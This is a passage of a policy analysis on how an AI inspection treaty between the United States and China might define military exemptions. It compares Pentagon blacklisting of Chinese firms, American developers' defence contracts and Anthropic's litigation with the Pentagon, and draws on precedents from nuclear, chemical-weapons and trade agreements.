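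Four days later, the same judge wrote the opinion in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). The court held that the Pentagon must normally warn a company before listing it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. It did not rule on whether the evidence against Hesai was good enough. These rulings did not remove Hesai or DJI from the list.

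Alibaba's case has so far produced no ruling on its listing. The company sued on 23 June 2026, alleging that the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily and without due process. It also challenged a separate law that stops the Pentagon from contracting with companies whose lobbyists work for listed firms. Because of this law, Washington's most powerful lobbying firms rushed to drop Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026).

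In July, a judge suspended the lobbying restriction for Alibaba after the company and the Pentagon agreed to the pause, according to the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. Because both sides had agreed, the suspension is little evidence of the judge's opinion of the case, although the Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026) presented it as an order to the Pentagon.

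The judge granted a contested injunction on 26 October, again only against the lobbying restriction. Alibaba stayed on the list and is still challenging its designation (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*).

Judges have therefore required the Pentagon to describe its evidence accurately, give its reasons and hear the company first, but they have not required much evidence. Boasberg described review in national security cases as "extremely deferential". No appeals court has decided how close a company's association with MIIT must be.

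If a treaty's review body treated Chinese claims as leniently, it would approve almost any claim backed by a genuine document, and a "Little Giant" certificate might be enough. Beijing would have an easier time than the Pentagon because it would be describing its own companies, so it would be unlikely to mistake a fund's portfolio for a shareholding.

American courts also hear these cases only because listing hurts the companies. WuXi's customers paused or cancelled work within weeks of its being listed. A carve-out would protect a company from inspection, so the company would have no reason to contest it. The other government would have to bring the challenge, probably knowing much less about the company than the company does.

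### Whether Beijing could cite the list

Suppose an AI agreement exempts companies "affiliated with the armed forces or defence authorities", and Beijing claims the exemption for every Alibaba data centre. The United States objects that Alibaba is a shopping and cloud computing business. China's lawyers could then produce the June notice, in which the deputy secretary of defence determined that Alibaba qualifies as a Chinese military company. Without agreeing with that determination, they could argue that the United States must classify Alibaba the same way for inspections as it does for its own purchasing.

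One reply is that the two decisions carry different risks. If the Pentagon wrongly lists a harmless company, it loses a possible supplier at most, and often loses nothing. Its ban on direct contracts with listed companies took effect on 30 June 2026, but Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense adds major technology automotive and biotechnology firms* (2026) predicted that the immediate impact would be limited, given the kinds of companies on the list. If a treaty wrongly exempts a harmless company, inspectors cannot see any of its computing. It is therefore reasonable to use a wide test for the Pentagon's list and a narrow one for treaty exemptions.

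This reply is sound, but the list is now harder to describe as a purchasing tool. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that section 1260H itself requires only publication, whereas the 1998 law let the president use emergency economic powers. Congress has since attached other penalties. Listed companies can't receive certain Department of Energy grants and loans, and from 2027 the Pentagon may not buy their products through third parties either. Boasberg compared the designation to a scarlet letter and cited a congressman who said the list was meant to "name and shame".

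The United States could also answer that its domestic standard is not the treaty's. American officials apply the 1260H definition on their own authority, and American judges defer to them. China would have agreed to neither arrangement, and negotiators could write a much narrower definition. This answer is strong if they do so but weak if they copy the word "affiliated" into the treaty without defining it, because the June notice would then be an official American example of how broadly the word can be read.

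It also matters whether the treaty excludes whole companies or only military workloads. The notice identifies companies but not which of their computers do military work. If the treaty excluded only military workloads, the Pentagon's labeling of Alibaba as a military company would not be enough for Beijing to show that any of Alibaba's chips should be closed to inspectors.

The companies' denials would embarrass Beijing. Alibaba told an American court that the Pentagon's determinations "have no basis in fact or law". It argues that its business is commercial and unconnected to China's military, according to *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (Dang, 2026). Sputnik reported that Alibaba has also denied taking part in military-civil fusion. DJI calls itself a non-military company in Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026).

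The Chinese state has taken the companies' side. Its foreign ministry says that Washington stretches the concept of national security to suppress foreign firms. *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI's Pentagon listing* (Chu 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes an expert who urged Chinese companies to defend themselves in court. To claim a military exemption for Alibaba, Beijing would have to drop that position or argue that the label is false but the United States is bound by it. Lawyers often argue in the alternative like this, but the argument would not persuade a review body that wanted evidence of actual military work.

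These firms might stop denying military ties under an agreement, because a carve-out would let military companies avoid inspection. But the label would still lose them business. If Beijing told a joint commission that Alibaba worked for the PLA, American officials on the commission would learn of the claim, and the Pentagon could try to use it to defend Alibaba's listing. The Pentagon might submit it as classified evidence, which the statute lets a judge review without showing it to the company. Alibaba might prefer inspection to losing its American customers, but a developer with no business in the United States would not face that choice.

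The argument from the list would matter most under a vague treaty with an outside reviewer. Beijing wouldn't need to persuade anyone under a self-judging clause, and the list would be irrelevant under a precise definition. Negotiators could address the argument by agreeing, in one sentence, that neither country's domestic lists count as evidence of whether a company qualifies.

The United States could also remove companies from the list before talks began. According to DLA Piper, the Pentagon announced a version in February 2026 and then withdrew it. The version published in June was almost identical but kept two memory-chip makers, YMTC and CXMT, that the February version had left out. The Pentagon can evidently change its mind about a large company within four months. But if it delisted Alibaba just before asking to inspect its data centres, Chinese negotiators would notice, and they could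 still cite the earlier notice that listed the company.

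## The same tests applied to American AI developers

If a treaty borrowed the Pentagon's definition of a Chinese military company, Beijing could apply it to American companies too. This section tests seven leading American AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Most of them sell directly to the armed forces, and the Pentagon usually announces the sales. On public evidence, they therefore meet narrower tests than most of the 14 Chinese developers do.

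### What the seven companies do for the Pentagon

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military tasks (CDAO 2025). The Pentagon may spend up to $200 million on each contract. That ceiling is more than a thousand times the average value of the contracts that nontraditional vendors won from the PLA in the Georgetown study. The four ceilings together exceed the total value of all the contracts in that study with a published price.

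If a developer spent an entire $200 million award on renting chips, at the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, it would get 100 million chip-hours. The invented chatbot company would need all 60,000 of its chips for about ten weeks to supply that much. The awards also pay for engineers and software, so the real amount of computing is surely lower, and the PLA may have classified contracts just as large. But drafters can't assume that every American military workload is too small to interest an inspector.

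Work on classified networks has spread quickly. Anthropic was the first developer to work on them, through the data-analysis company Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight more companies' technology on its classified networks, up to top secret. The eight include five of the panel's developers: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon (through its cloud division) and xAI (through SpaceX). It was unclear which of them were already authorised to operate there.

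Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter to the Pentagon that OpenAI and xAI had made separate classified deals in February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes the company's deal as limited to cloud computing, with cleared OpenAI staff staying involved.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent computing power to the military. Since December 2022, they and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Anthropic has trained models in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, so a carve-out covering all of Amazon could also hide some of Anthropic's training.

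Several developers have partnered with arms makers and military software companies. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between OpenAI and Anduril, Microsoft and Palantir, and Meta and Lockheed Martin. Fujimoto and Benz expect such partnerships to put the most advanced commercial models into existing military tools (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026).

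Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, as DeepSeek has with its own, but it has also publicly offered them for defence work, which DeepSeek has not. Its partners are Amazon, Lockheed Martin, Microsoft, Oracle and Palantir (*Meta Amazon Microsoft partner on defense AI initiative*). These contractors handle the government's security and purchasing rules, as *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* explains, so a Pentagon award for a Llama-based tool might never name Meta. Meta has also invested in Scale AI, a data company that won a $500 million Pentagon contract in May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). An any-contract test would cover Meta only if it counted work through contractors or contracts won by partly owned companies.

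The table applies the tests in the same way as the table for Chinese developers and again leaves out clearance. A dash means the cited sources give no company position.

| Developer | Public evidence of a military tie | Company's position | Narrowest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2025 award; classified agreements; partnership with Anduril | Says its models will not power autonomous weapons | Repeat supply |
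| xAI | July 2025 award; classified agreements | — | Repeat supply |
| Google | July 2025 award; classified agreement; cloud contract | — | Repeat supply |
| Microsoft | Classified agreement; cloud contract; partnership with Palantir | — | Repeat supply |
| Amazon | Classified agreement; cloud contract | — | Repeat supply |
| Anthropic | July 2025 award; classified work through Palantir | Refuses two military uses | Any contract, or repeat supply if work through contractors counts |
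| Meta | Llama supplied through contractors; investment in Scale AI | Wants to "play its part" | Affiliation, or any contract if work through contractors counts |

None of the seven developers passes the ownership test, because neither the armed forces nor a state arms maker owns any of them. But almost all American arms makers are private, so negotiators might want the test to count private ones too. xAI could then qualify through its parent, SpaceX, which launches military satellites.

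The nearest American equivalent of China's secrecy qualification is a facility security clearance. Anthropic obtained one at the top secret level after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The five developers with classified agreements almost certainly hold or are seeking similar clearances. Meta's case is doubtful because its contractors may hold the clearances instead.

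An affiliation test written in general terms would cover all seven companies, although one that named MIIT or fusion zones would miss them all. Even Meta, whose contractual ties are the weakest, would probably qualify through its staff. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) reports that the US Army has appointed senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir to a new unit called Detachment 201. If a treaty copied the 1260H phrase "close formal or informal association", it would be fairly easy to argue that having an executive in an army unit brings Meta within it.

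### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its AI model, Claude, and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans.

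On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

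Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws on 3 March. A day later, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

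Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The court found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had not met the requirements of the first law. The government had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but by the time of the ruling it no longer disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

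The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. It declined to pause the second designation, describing the harm as "financial harm to a single private company" (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September, it upheld that designation by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

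Lin thought the government was punishing speech, while the appeals court thought it was reacting to a refused contract term. The courts also applied different definitions of a security risk. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, whereas the law in the appeals case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working. The appeals judges said this broader definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They reasoned that Anthropic shapes every new version of Claude, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The same conduct therefore met one definition but not the other, and a few words in a carve-out's qualifying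 test could make just as much difference.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

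So an American developer could refuse the Pentagon in public, sue it, win one of two cases and stay in business. But the government could make refusal very expensive. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures she had suspended would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting from the appeals ruling, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument about American companies in general in its request for a rehearing (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

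The dispute also shows how a government could cause a company to lose a carve-out. Anthropic's July 2025 award was for two years, so the company should pass an any-contract test until mid-2027 unless the Pentagon ends the award sooner. Under a test based on current military work, Anthropic might stop qualifying once the Pentagon finished removing its products. Foreign inspectors could then enter Anthropic's data centres but not its competitors', which would give the Pentagon another way to punish a supplier. Anthropic might still qualify through the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department and reportedly began using the company's Mythos model in April.

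### Compulsion and consent in the two countries

Chinese and American developers can both avoid ordinary military work by not bidding for it. Chinese companies have also stalled other parts of the state, as Didi did when it handed over its data on paper. But none of the panel's Chinese developers has publicly rejected a demand from the PLA, as Anthropic did with one from the Pentagon. American refusals have become rarer, however. Mishra and colleagues note that Google, Meta and OpenAI once banned military use of their models and have since dropped the bans.

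The two countries differ most in their courts. Anthropic obtained the government's internal memos through its lawsuit, and a judge compared them with what officials had said in public. American courts hear national security cases, although the appeals ruling shows that judges are cautious in them. In China, the Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing suits over acts of state in national defence, so a Chinese developer that objected to a PLA demand would have to rely on private lobbying.

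The Pentagon's public announcements identify most of its leading American AI suppliers and sometimes the maximum value of their contracts, but give little detail about the terms. Warren complained in July 2026 that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the eight classified agreements, except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She asked for the full contracts and whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms. The PLA's public records have similar gaps, so a review body would need documents from each government to learn what its classified work involved.

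Both countries keep classified AI work on separate systems. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, as a fixed copy that Anthropic could not view, alter or shut down after delivery. The PLA has sought a similar arrangement, requesting Chinese models that can run on isolated networks. Inspectors could leave such systems alone and still examine the developers' own data centres.

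Training is harder to separate into civilian and military work. A developer that trained one model for both the public and the armed forces could claim that the whole training run was military, even if most of the model's users were civilians. Drafters would need to say whether later military use makes a model's training exempt. They would face the same problem with the PLA and Qwen, although Alibaba may not have trained Qwen with the PLA in mind. Anthropic made Claude Gov specifically for government customers.

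Much American military use of AI is unclassified. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, in its first five months, according to DefenseScoop. The platform handles only unclassified data, so it would remain open to inspection under a carve-out for classified work but not under one for military work.

The two governments' powers to compel companies are more alike than their courts are. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. This power is easier to use in one respect than China's power to requisition data centres, because it doesn't require a mobilisation. However, China's intelligence law also applies in peacetime.

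President Biden used the Defense Production Act in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report large training runs, and Trump revoked the order in 2025. It is much less certain that the act could force a developer to retrain a model or drop its terms of use. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic but designated the company instead, so no court had to decide the question.

The president also has other ways to pressure developers. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June 2026 required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying models that troops depend on. That month, the government also ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight. An availability test would therefore cover every American developer as easily as every Chinese one.

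### Whether the United States practises fusion too

Chinese foreign ministry spokespeople have responded to American sanctions by saying that the United States also practises military-civil fusion, and that many of its large companies serve both civilian and military customers. The 2026 agreements give them better evidence for that claim. The Pentagon said the agreements would help create an "AI-first fighting force", and nearly every leading American developer now has some part in the effort.

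The usual American reply is that companies work for the Pentagon voluntarily, because they want the business and can turn it down. This view has support on both sides of the Anthropic dispute. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, as long as it does not punish those that refuse. Joel Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the designation but agreed that a company may "decline its business". Thayer objected to a company supplying a critical system and then keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

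The reply is true of most American contracts, but also of most Chinese ones, since companies generally choose to bid for PLA work. Hegseth's ultimatum weakens the reply further, because he threatened to compel a company that had already refused.

The Chinese charge goes too far in the other direction. A Chinese developer that received a secret request from an intelligence agency would have no clear legal right to refuse or disclose it. Anthropic published its refusal and took the government to court. That difference matters a great deal to the company and to anyone comparing the two political systems, but it has little bearing on most of the qualifying tests, which depend on whether a developer does military work or could be ordered to do it. A developer that sells to the Pentagon or the PLA would qualify under a contract test whether it sells willingly or reluctantly.

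### Which wordings would treat the two countries differently

The table compares how many developers on each panel would pass each test on public evidence.

| Test | Chinese developers (of 14) | American developers (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Probably none | None, or xAI if private defence contractors count |
| Clearance | Unknown | Probably 6 |
| Repeat supply | 1, or 2 with iFlytek | 5, or 6 with Anthropic |
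| Any contract | Up to 5 | 6, or 7 with Meta |
| Affiliation, in general terms | 11, and probably all 14 | 7 |
| Availability | 14 | 7 |

The availability test would exempt every developer on both panels from inspection, and a broad affiliation test would exempt nearly all of them. An ownership test would leave nearly all of them open to inspection, but it would treat the two countries' arms makers differently, exempting CETC's laboratories but not Lockheed Martin's.

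The contract tests produce the largest gap between the two countries. On public evidence, they would exclude most of the leading American developers but only a minority of the Chinese ones, the opposite of what American warnings about fusion would suggest. Some of this gap is probably real, because the Pentagon buys directly from the largest developers, while the PLA's published contracts go mostly to smaller companies and integrators. The rest may reflect secrecy. Beijing could narrow the gap by showing a review body its classified contracts or by awarding new ones.

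A carve-out test that named Chinese institutions, such as fusion zones, fusion funds or MIIT, would favour China because it would protect only Chinese developers. An American negotiator might still want to use these terms because American law already uses some of them to identify military companies.

The result of a clearance test would depend on which documents counted. A test that required a weapons research licence might exclude few developers in either country, since building a chatbot for a military office is not weapons research. A test that counted any permission to handle secrets would cover most of the American panel and an unknown number of Chinese developers.

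## How earlier inspection agreements separated civilian from military sites

Drafters of an AI carve-out could adapt wording from earlier inspection agreements. Uranium plants and chemical factories can also serve both civilian and military purposes, and for decades governments have let foreign inspectors into them while trying to protect military secrets. Some agreements kept their exclusions narrow, while others let the host country restrict access as much as it liked.

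### Nuclear safeguards in the United States and China

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts their nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not require these checks, called safeguards, for the five members it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China. The United States volunteered for them in an agreement signed in 1977, to show other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

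The American agreement covers every facility except those "associated with activities with direct national security significance", according to the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The word "direct" makes this exception fairly narrow, since almost any power station has some indirect value to national defence. But the United States decides for itself which facilities qualify. Federal agencies assess each plant, and the State Department sends the list to Congress and then to the IAEA, according to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*. Article 1(b), quoted in the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, also lets the United States add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate".

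The United States has used this freedom to list more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities. The NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018) identifies each by name, place and licence number. By December 2020, the IAEA had inspected only 12 of them and had selected none since 2010. (Another NRC page gives the number as 13, including six power reactors.) Four more facilities only had to submit accounting reports. These figures exclude Energy Department sites. In 2022, the only American site under safeguards was a storage facility, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024).

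The IAEA could have chosen many more sites from the list, so the national security exclusion does not explain these low numbers. It tends to choose plants involved in international trade, or where it can practise methods for use in other countries. It learns very little from inspecting a power station in a country that already has thousands of warheads. An AI inspectorate would have much more reason to visit American and Chinese sites, so a self-judging list could cause a great deal of trouble in an AI agreement, even though it caused little in the nuclear case.

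China's offer was narrower from the start. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported that China promised in 1985 to open "some of its civilian nuclear installations" without saying which. The resulting treaty, published in French as the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), covers only the peaceful facilities that China designates. China can leave a facility off the list without showing that it matters to national security, and may change the list as it sees fit. It can also withdraw nuclear material from an inspected facility by notifying the IAEA, and safeguards on that material then end.

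The IAEA has more authority once it picks a facility from China's list. If its board finds that inspectors can't verify what has happened to the material there, China can't take that finding to arbitration. China can reject individual inspectors, but if repeated rejections obstruct the work, the matter goes to the board. Especially sensitive design information can stay on premises in China, as long as inspectors can return to read it. An AI agreement could handle training logs the same way, which would avoid some obstacles in Chinese data export law.

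China said in 2004 that it had submitted nine facilities for safeguards. Hiroshima for Global Peace lists one power reactor and one enrichment plant under safeguards in 2022, when China had more than 50 power reactors. The IAEA reported that year that nobody had withdrawn material from the selected facilities in France, Russia or Britain. It did not say the same of China and the United States, which suggests that both had used their right to withdraw material.

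A similar clause would be very damaging in an AI agreement. Without breaking any rule, Beijing could list all three of the hypothetical chatbot company's data centres, wait for inspectors to count the 60,000 chips, and then withdraw 20,000 of them by sending a letter. The chip-hour accounting would no longer cover those chips.

### The Additional Protocols

The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in the 1990s to strengthen its inspection rights, after it learned that Iraq had hidden nuclear weapons work from inspectors. The protocol requires states to declare more of their nuclear research and manufacturing. It also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond the usual inspection points, often at short notice. According to the IAEA, states under full safeguards that adopt the protocol must accept all of it, but the nuclear-weapon states can choose which parts to accept. NTI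 (2021), an American non-proliferation organisation, reports that all five nuclear-weapon states have protocols that differ significantly from the standard text, as does India.

The American protocol allows complementary access visits, and the United States was the first nuclear-weapon state to host one. Article 1.b excludes activities of direct national security significance and any locations or information associated with them, so the United States can exclude less than a whole facility. It can also use managed access, in which it shows inspectors part of a site while protecting the rest. The U.S. Code describes American acceptance of the protocol as completely voluntary. Congress also recorded that the United States would not allow inspections of excluded locations or declare any information about them, so the IAEA can't know how many there are.

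China's protocol has no provision for complementary access, so it has little need for an exclusion from it. Comparing only the exclusion clauses could therefore make the United States look like the more secretive of the two. A fair comparison of AI carve-outs would also have to start with what inspectors could see if nobody invoked them.

### India's separation plan

India is a closer parallel to military-civil fusion, because its civilian and military nuclear programmes developed together and shared sites, staff and fuel. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most countries refused to sell it nuclear fuel or reactors. In 2005, President George W. Bush offered to reopen that trade if India separated its civilian facilities from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones.

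In March 2006, India announced a plan to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, including those under construction, under safeguards in stages by 2014. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, so the plan added eight.

India used a broad test to decide which facilities stayed closed to inspectors. It would keep a facility closed if it judged that inspections would harm national security. It could also keep one closed for being in "a larger hub of strategic significance", even if the facility did no strategic work itself. A similar rule for AI would exempt a shopping company's data centre if it was next to a PLA computing centre. India made these decisions alone and kept the sole right to decide whether future reactors were civilian.

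The hardest bargaining was over breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use. American negotiators wanted them on the civilian list. Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's atomic energy department, publicly refused a month before the deal, citing energy supplies and strategic interests. The Americans gave way. In return, India accepted permanent safeguards on the reactors it listed, but it tied those safeguards to guaranteed fuel supplies and reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if the supplies stopped.

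Critics objected that the plan would help India make more bombs. Zia Mian, a physicist at Princeton, and three colleagues estimated in 2006 that the breeder reactor then under construction could produce about 130 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, roughly four times India's existing output. Imported fuel would also let India save its own scarce uranium for weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, supported the deal because it would bring more of India's reactors under inspection.

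ElBaradei was right about the inspections. Hiroshima for Global Peace lists 11 Indian power reactors, three fuel plants and two storage facilities under safeguards at the end of 2022. The reactor count may be 11 rather than 14 because it treats some twin units as one. The total is 16 sites, compared with two in China and one in the United States, even though India's exclusion was worded more broadly than the American one. India wanted foreign fuel and reactors, and its suppliers insisted on inspections. As in the dispute over Chinese audit firms, access depended heavily on what the host stood to lose by refusing.

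India could lawfully make plutonium for weapons in the reactors it kept closed to inspectors, as the nuclear-weapon states could at their own excluded sites. These exclusions therefore hid military work that the agreements allowed. If an AI agreement banned large training runs everywhere, however, a closed data centre could hide a banned run.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

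The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to an AI agreement in this respect, because it bans chemical weapons on military bases as well as in factories, and so exempts no class of site. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection anywhere in that country, including at military or undeclared sites, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours of receiving the request.

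The host protects its secrets through managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and it can ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion some other way. An exclusion may therefore be as small as a single document or machine. The host initially decides what to cover, but the inspectors report how much access they had, and the council considers their report.

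Operators of an AI data centre could apply these rules fairly easily by covering military documents while inspectors counted the chips and measured their power use.

The United States weakened this arrangement in its own law. Section 307 of the 1998 act that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The Senate also insisted that no chemical samples leave the country for analysis. Arms control specialists complained that other states would copy these provisions. The convention doesn't allow reservations to its articles, so a refusal under section 307 would probably breach the convention while being legal under American law.

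China has hosted several hundred OPCW inspections, by its own government's count, many of them connected with chemical weapons that Japanese forces left behind in the Second World War. This is decent evidence that China will accept frequent visits by foreign inspectors under agreed rules, but weaker evidence about sites it wants to keep secret. The US State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance, because of research at Chinese military institutes on drug-like chemicals that could serve as weapons. The United States has never requested a challenge inspection to investigate this concern.

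No other member has either, even though the treaty has been in force for nearly 30 years. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), draw on data about 33 arms control treaties and write that states do not invoke such inspections when the suspected violator has a great-power patron. In a US-China agreement, the suspect would itself be a great power. The accuser would also have to reveal some of what it knew, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

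Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that AI inspections start automatically when, for example, electricity data shows unexplained computing, so that no government has to make an accusation. That would help, but they don't discuss what a host country could withhold from inspectors, or whether inspectors could enter military sites at all.

Managed access is promising, but it has never been tested in a challenge inspection against a state determined to cheat. Britain tried it at its own military sites during the treaty negotiations and found that the procedure could protect most secrets. These exercises could not show whether inspectors would catch a violation, because the hosts had none to hide.

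### Who judges a security claim

The best-known dispute over who judges a state's security claims comes from trade law. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that the words "it considers" let each member decide for itself whether the clause applies.

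A World Trade Organization panel rejected that view in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory to reach Central Asia, and Russia invoked the security exception. The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It let Russia define its own essential security interests, as long as Russia did so in good faith, and required only that the restrictions be a plausible way to protect them. Russia won easily because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in crisis since 2014. But the panel added that a state in a less obvious emergency would have to explain its interests in more detail.

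In 1986, the International Court of Justice reviewed an American security claim under a treaty with Nicaragua. The court noted that the treaty did not contain the phrase "it considers", and judged for itself whether the American measures were necessary.

An AI carve-out could similarly divide the decision between the state and a review body. Suppose it exempts computing jobs that the armed forces have ordered under contract and whose contents the state considers secret. The state would decide what is secret, but the review body could still ask to see the contract. If the clause instead exempted "any facility that a party considers important to its security", the review body could check almost nothing except the party's good faith.

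The United States has not accepted the 2019 ruling. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected its claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium, which China and others had challenged, and its labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. The United States replied that the WTO has no authority to review national security decisions. It appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no members since 2020, so the rulings have had no legal effect.

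China has argued for review of national security claims when it is the complainant. It brought one of the steel cases, and in December 2022 it challenged American export controls on chips. But it justifies its own export controls, such as those on gallium and rare earths, as necessary for national security. If Beijing wanted a self-judging carve-out in an AI agreement, it could cite the arguments the United States has made for decades in favor of self-judging exceptions.

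### Military exemptions in AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems when they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved. The Act therefore covers an arms maker's office chatbot but may exempt a targeting system from a shopping company. According to its preamble, the Act also covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, and military systems later used for civilian work, even temporarily.

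If an inspection agreement exempted only "exclusively" military facilities, then the more military-civil fusion mixed military and civilian work, the fewer sites China could exempt. Beijing could cite Party policy to argue that Alibaba's data centres serve national defence, but they would not qualify because they also serve shoppers.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights has much looser wording. It does not cover "matters relating to national defence", and its members need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. China could easily use its military-civil fusion policy to link nearly every large developer to national security. Such loose wording may have been tolerable because the convention does not provide for inspections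 of data centres, but it would be a bad model for a treaty that did.

Neither text has been tested against a rival government that wants to hide a training run. European companies also have little reason to call a commercial product military. Under an inspection treaty, a developer could meet the "exclusively" requirement by moving a large training run to a cluster with no civilian customers, unless the treaty also limited the size of such clusters.

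### What draft AI agreements do with military computing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes lighter inspections for military data centres but does not exempt them. Each state would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location and the number and type of its chips, with updates at least every 90 days. At sites sensitive for national security, inspectors could have less physical access and rely more on automated checks. According to its notes, armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but their data centres would still have to be checked for dangerous AI work.

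A technical body would decide how to inspect each site, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Neither could therefore exempt its own data centre by calling it military. China could block lighter treatment for a Pentagon cluster, but it could also block an inspection method it found too intrusive for a PLA cluster.

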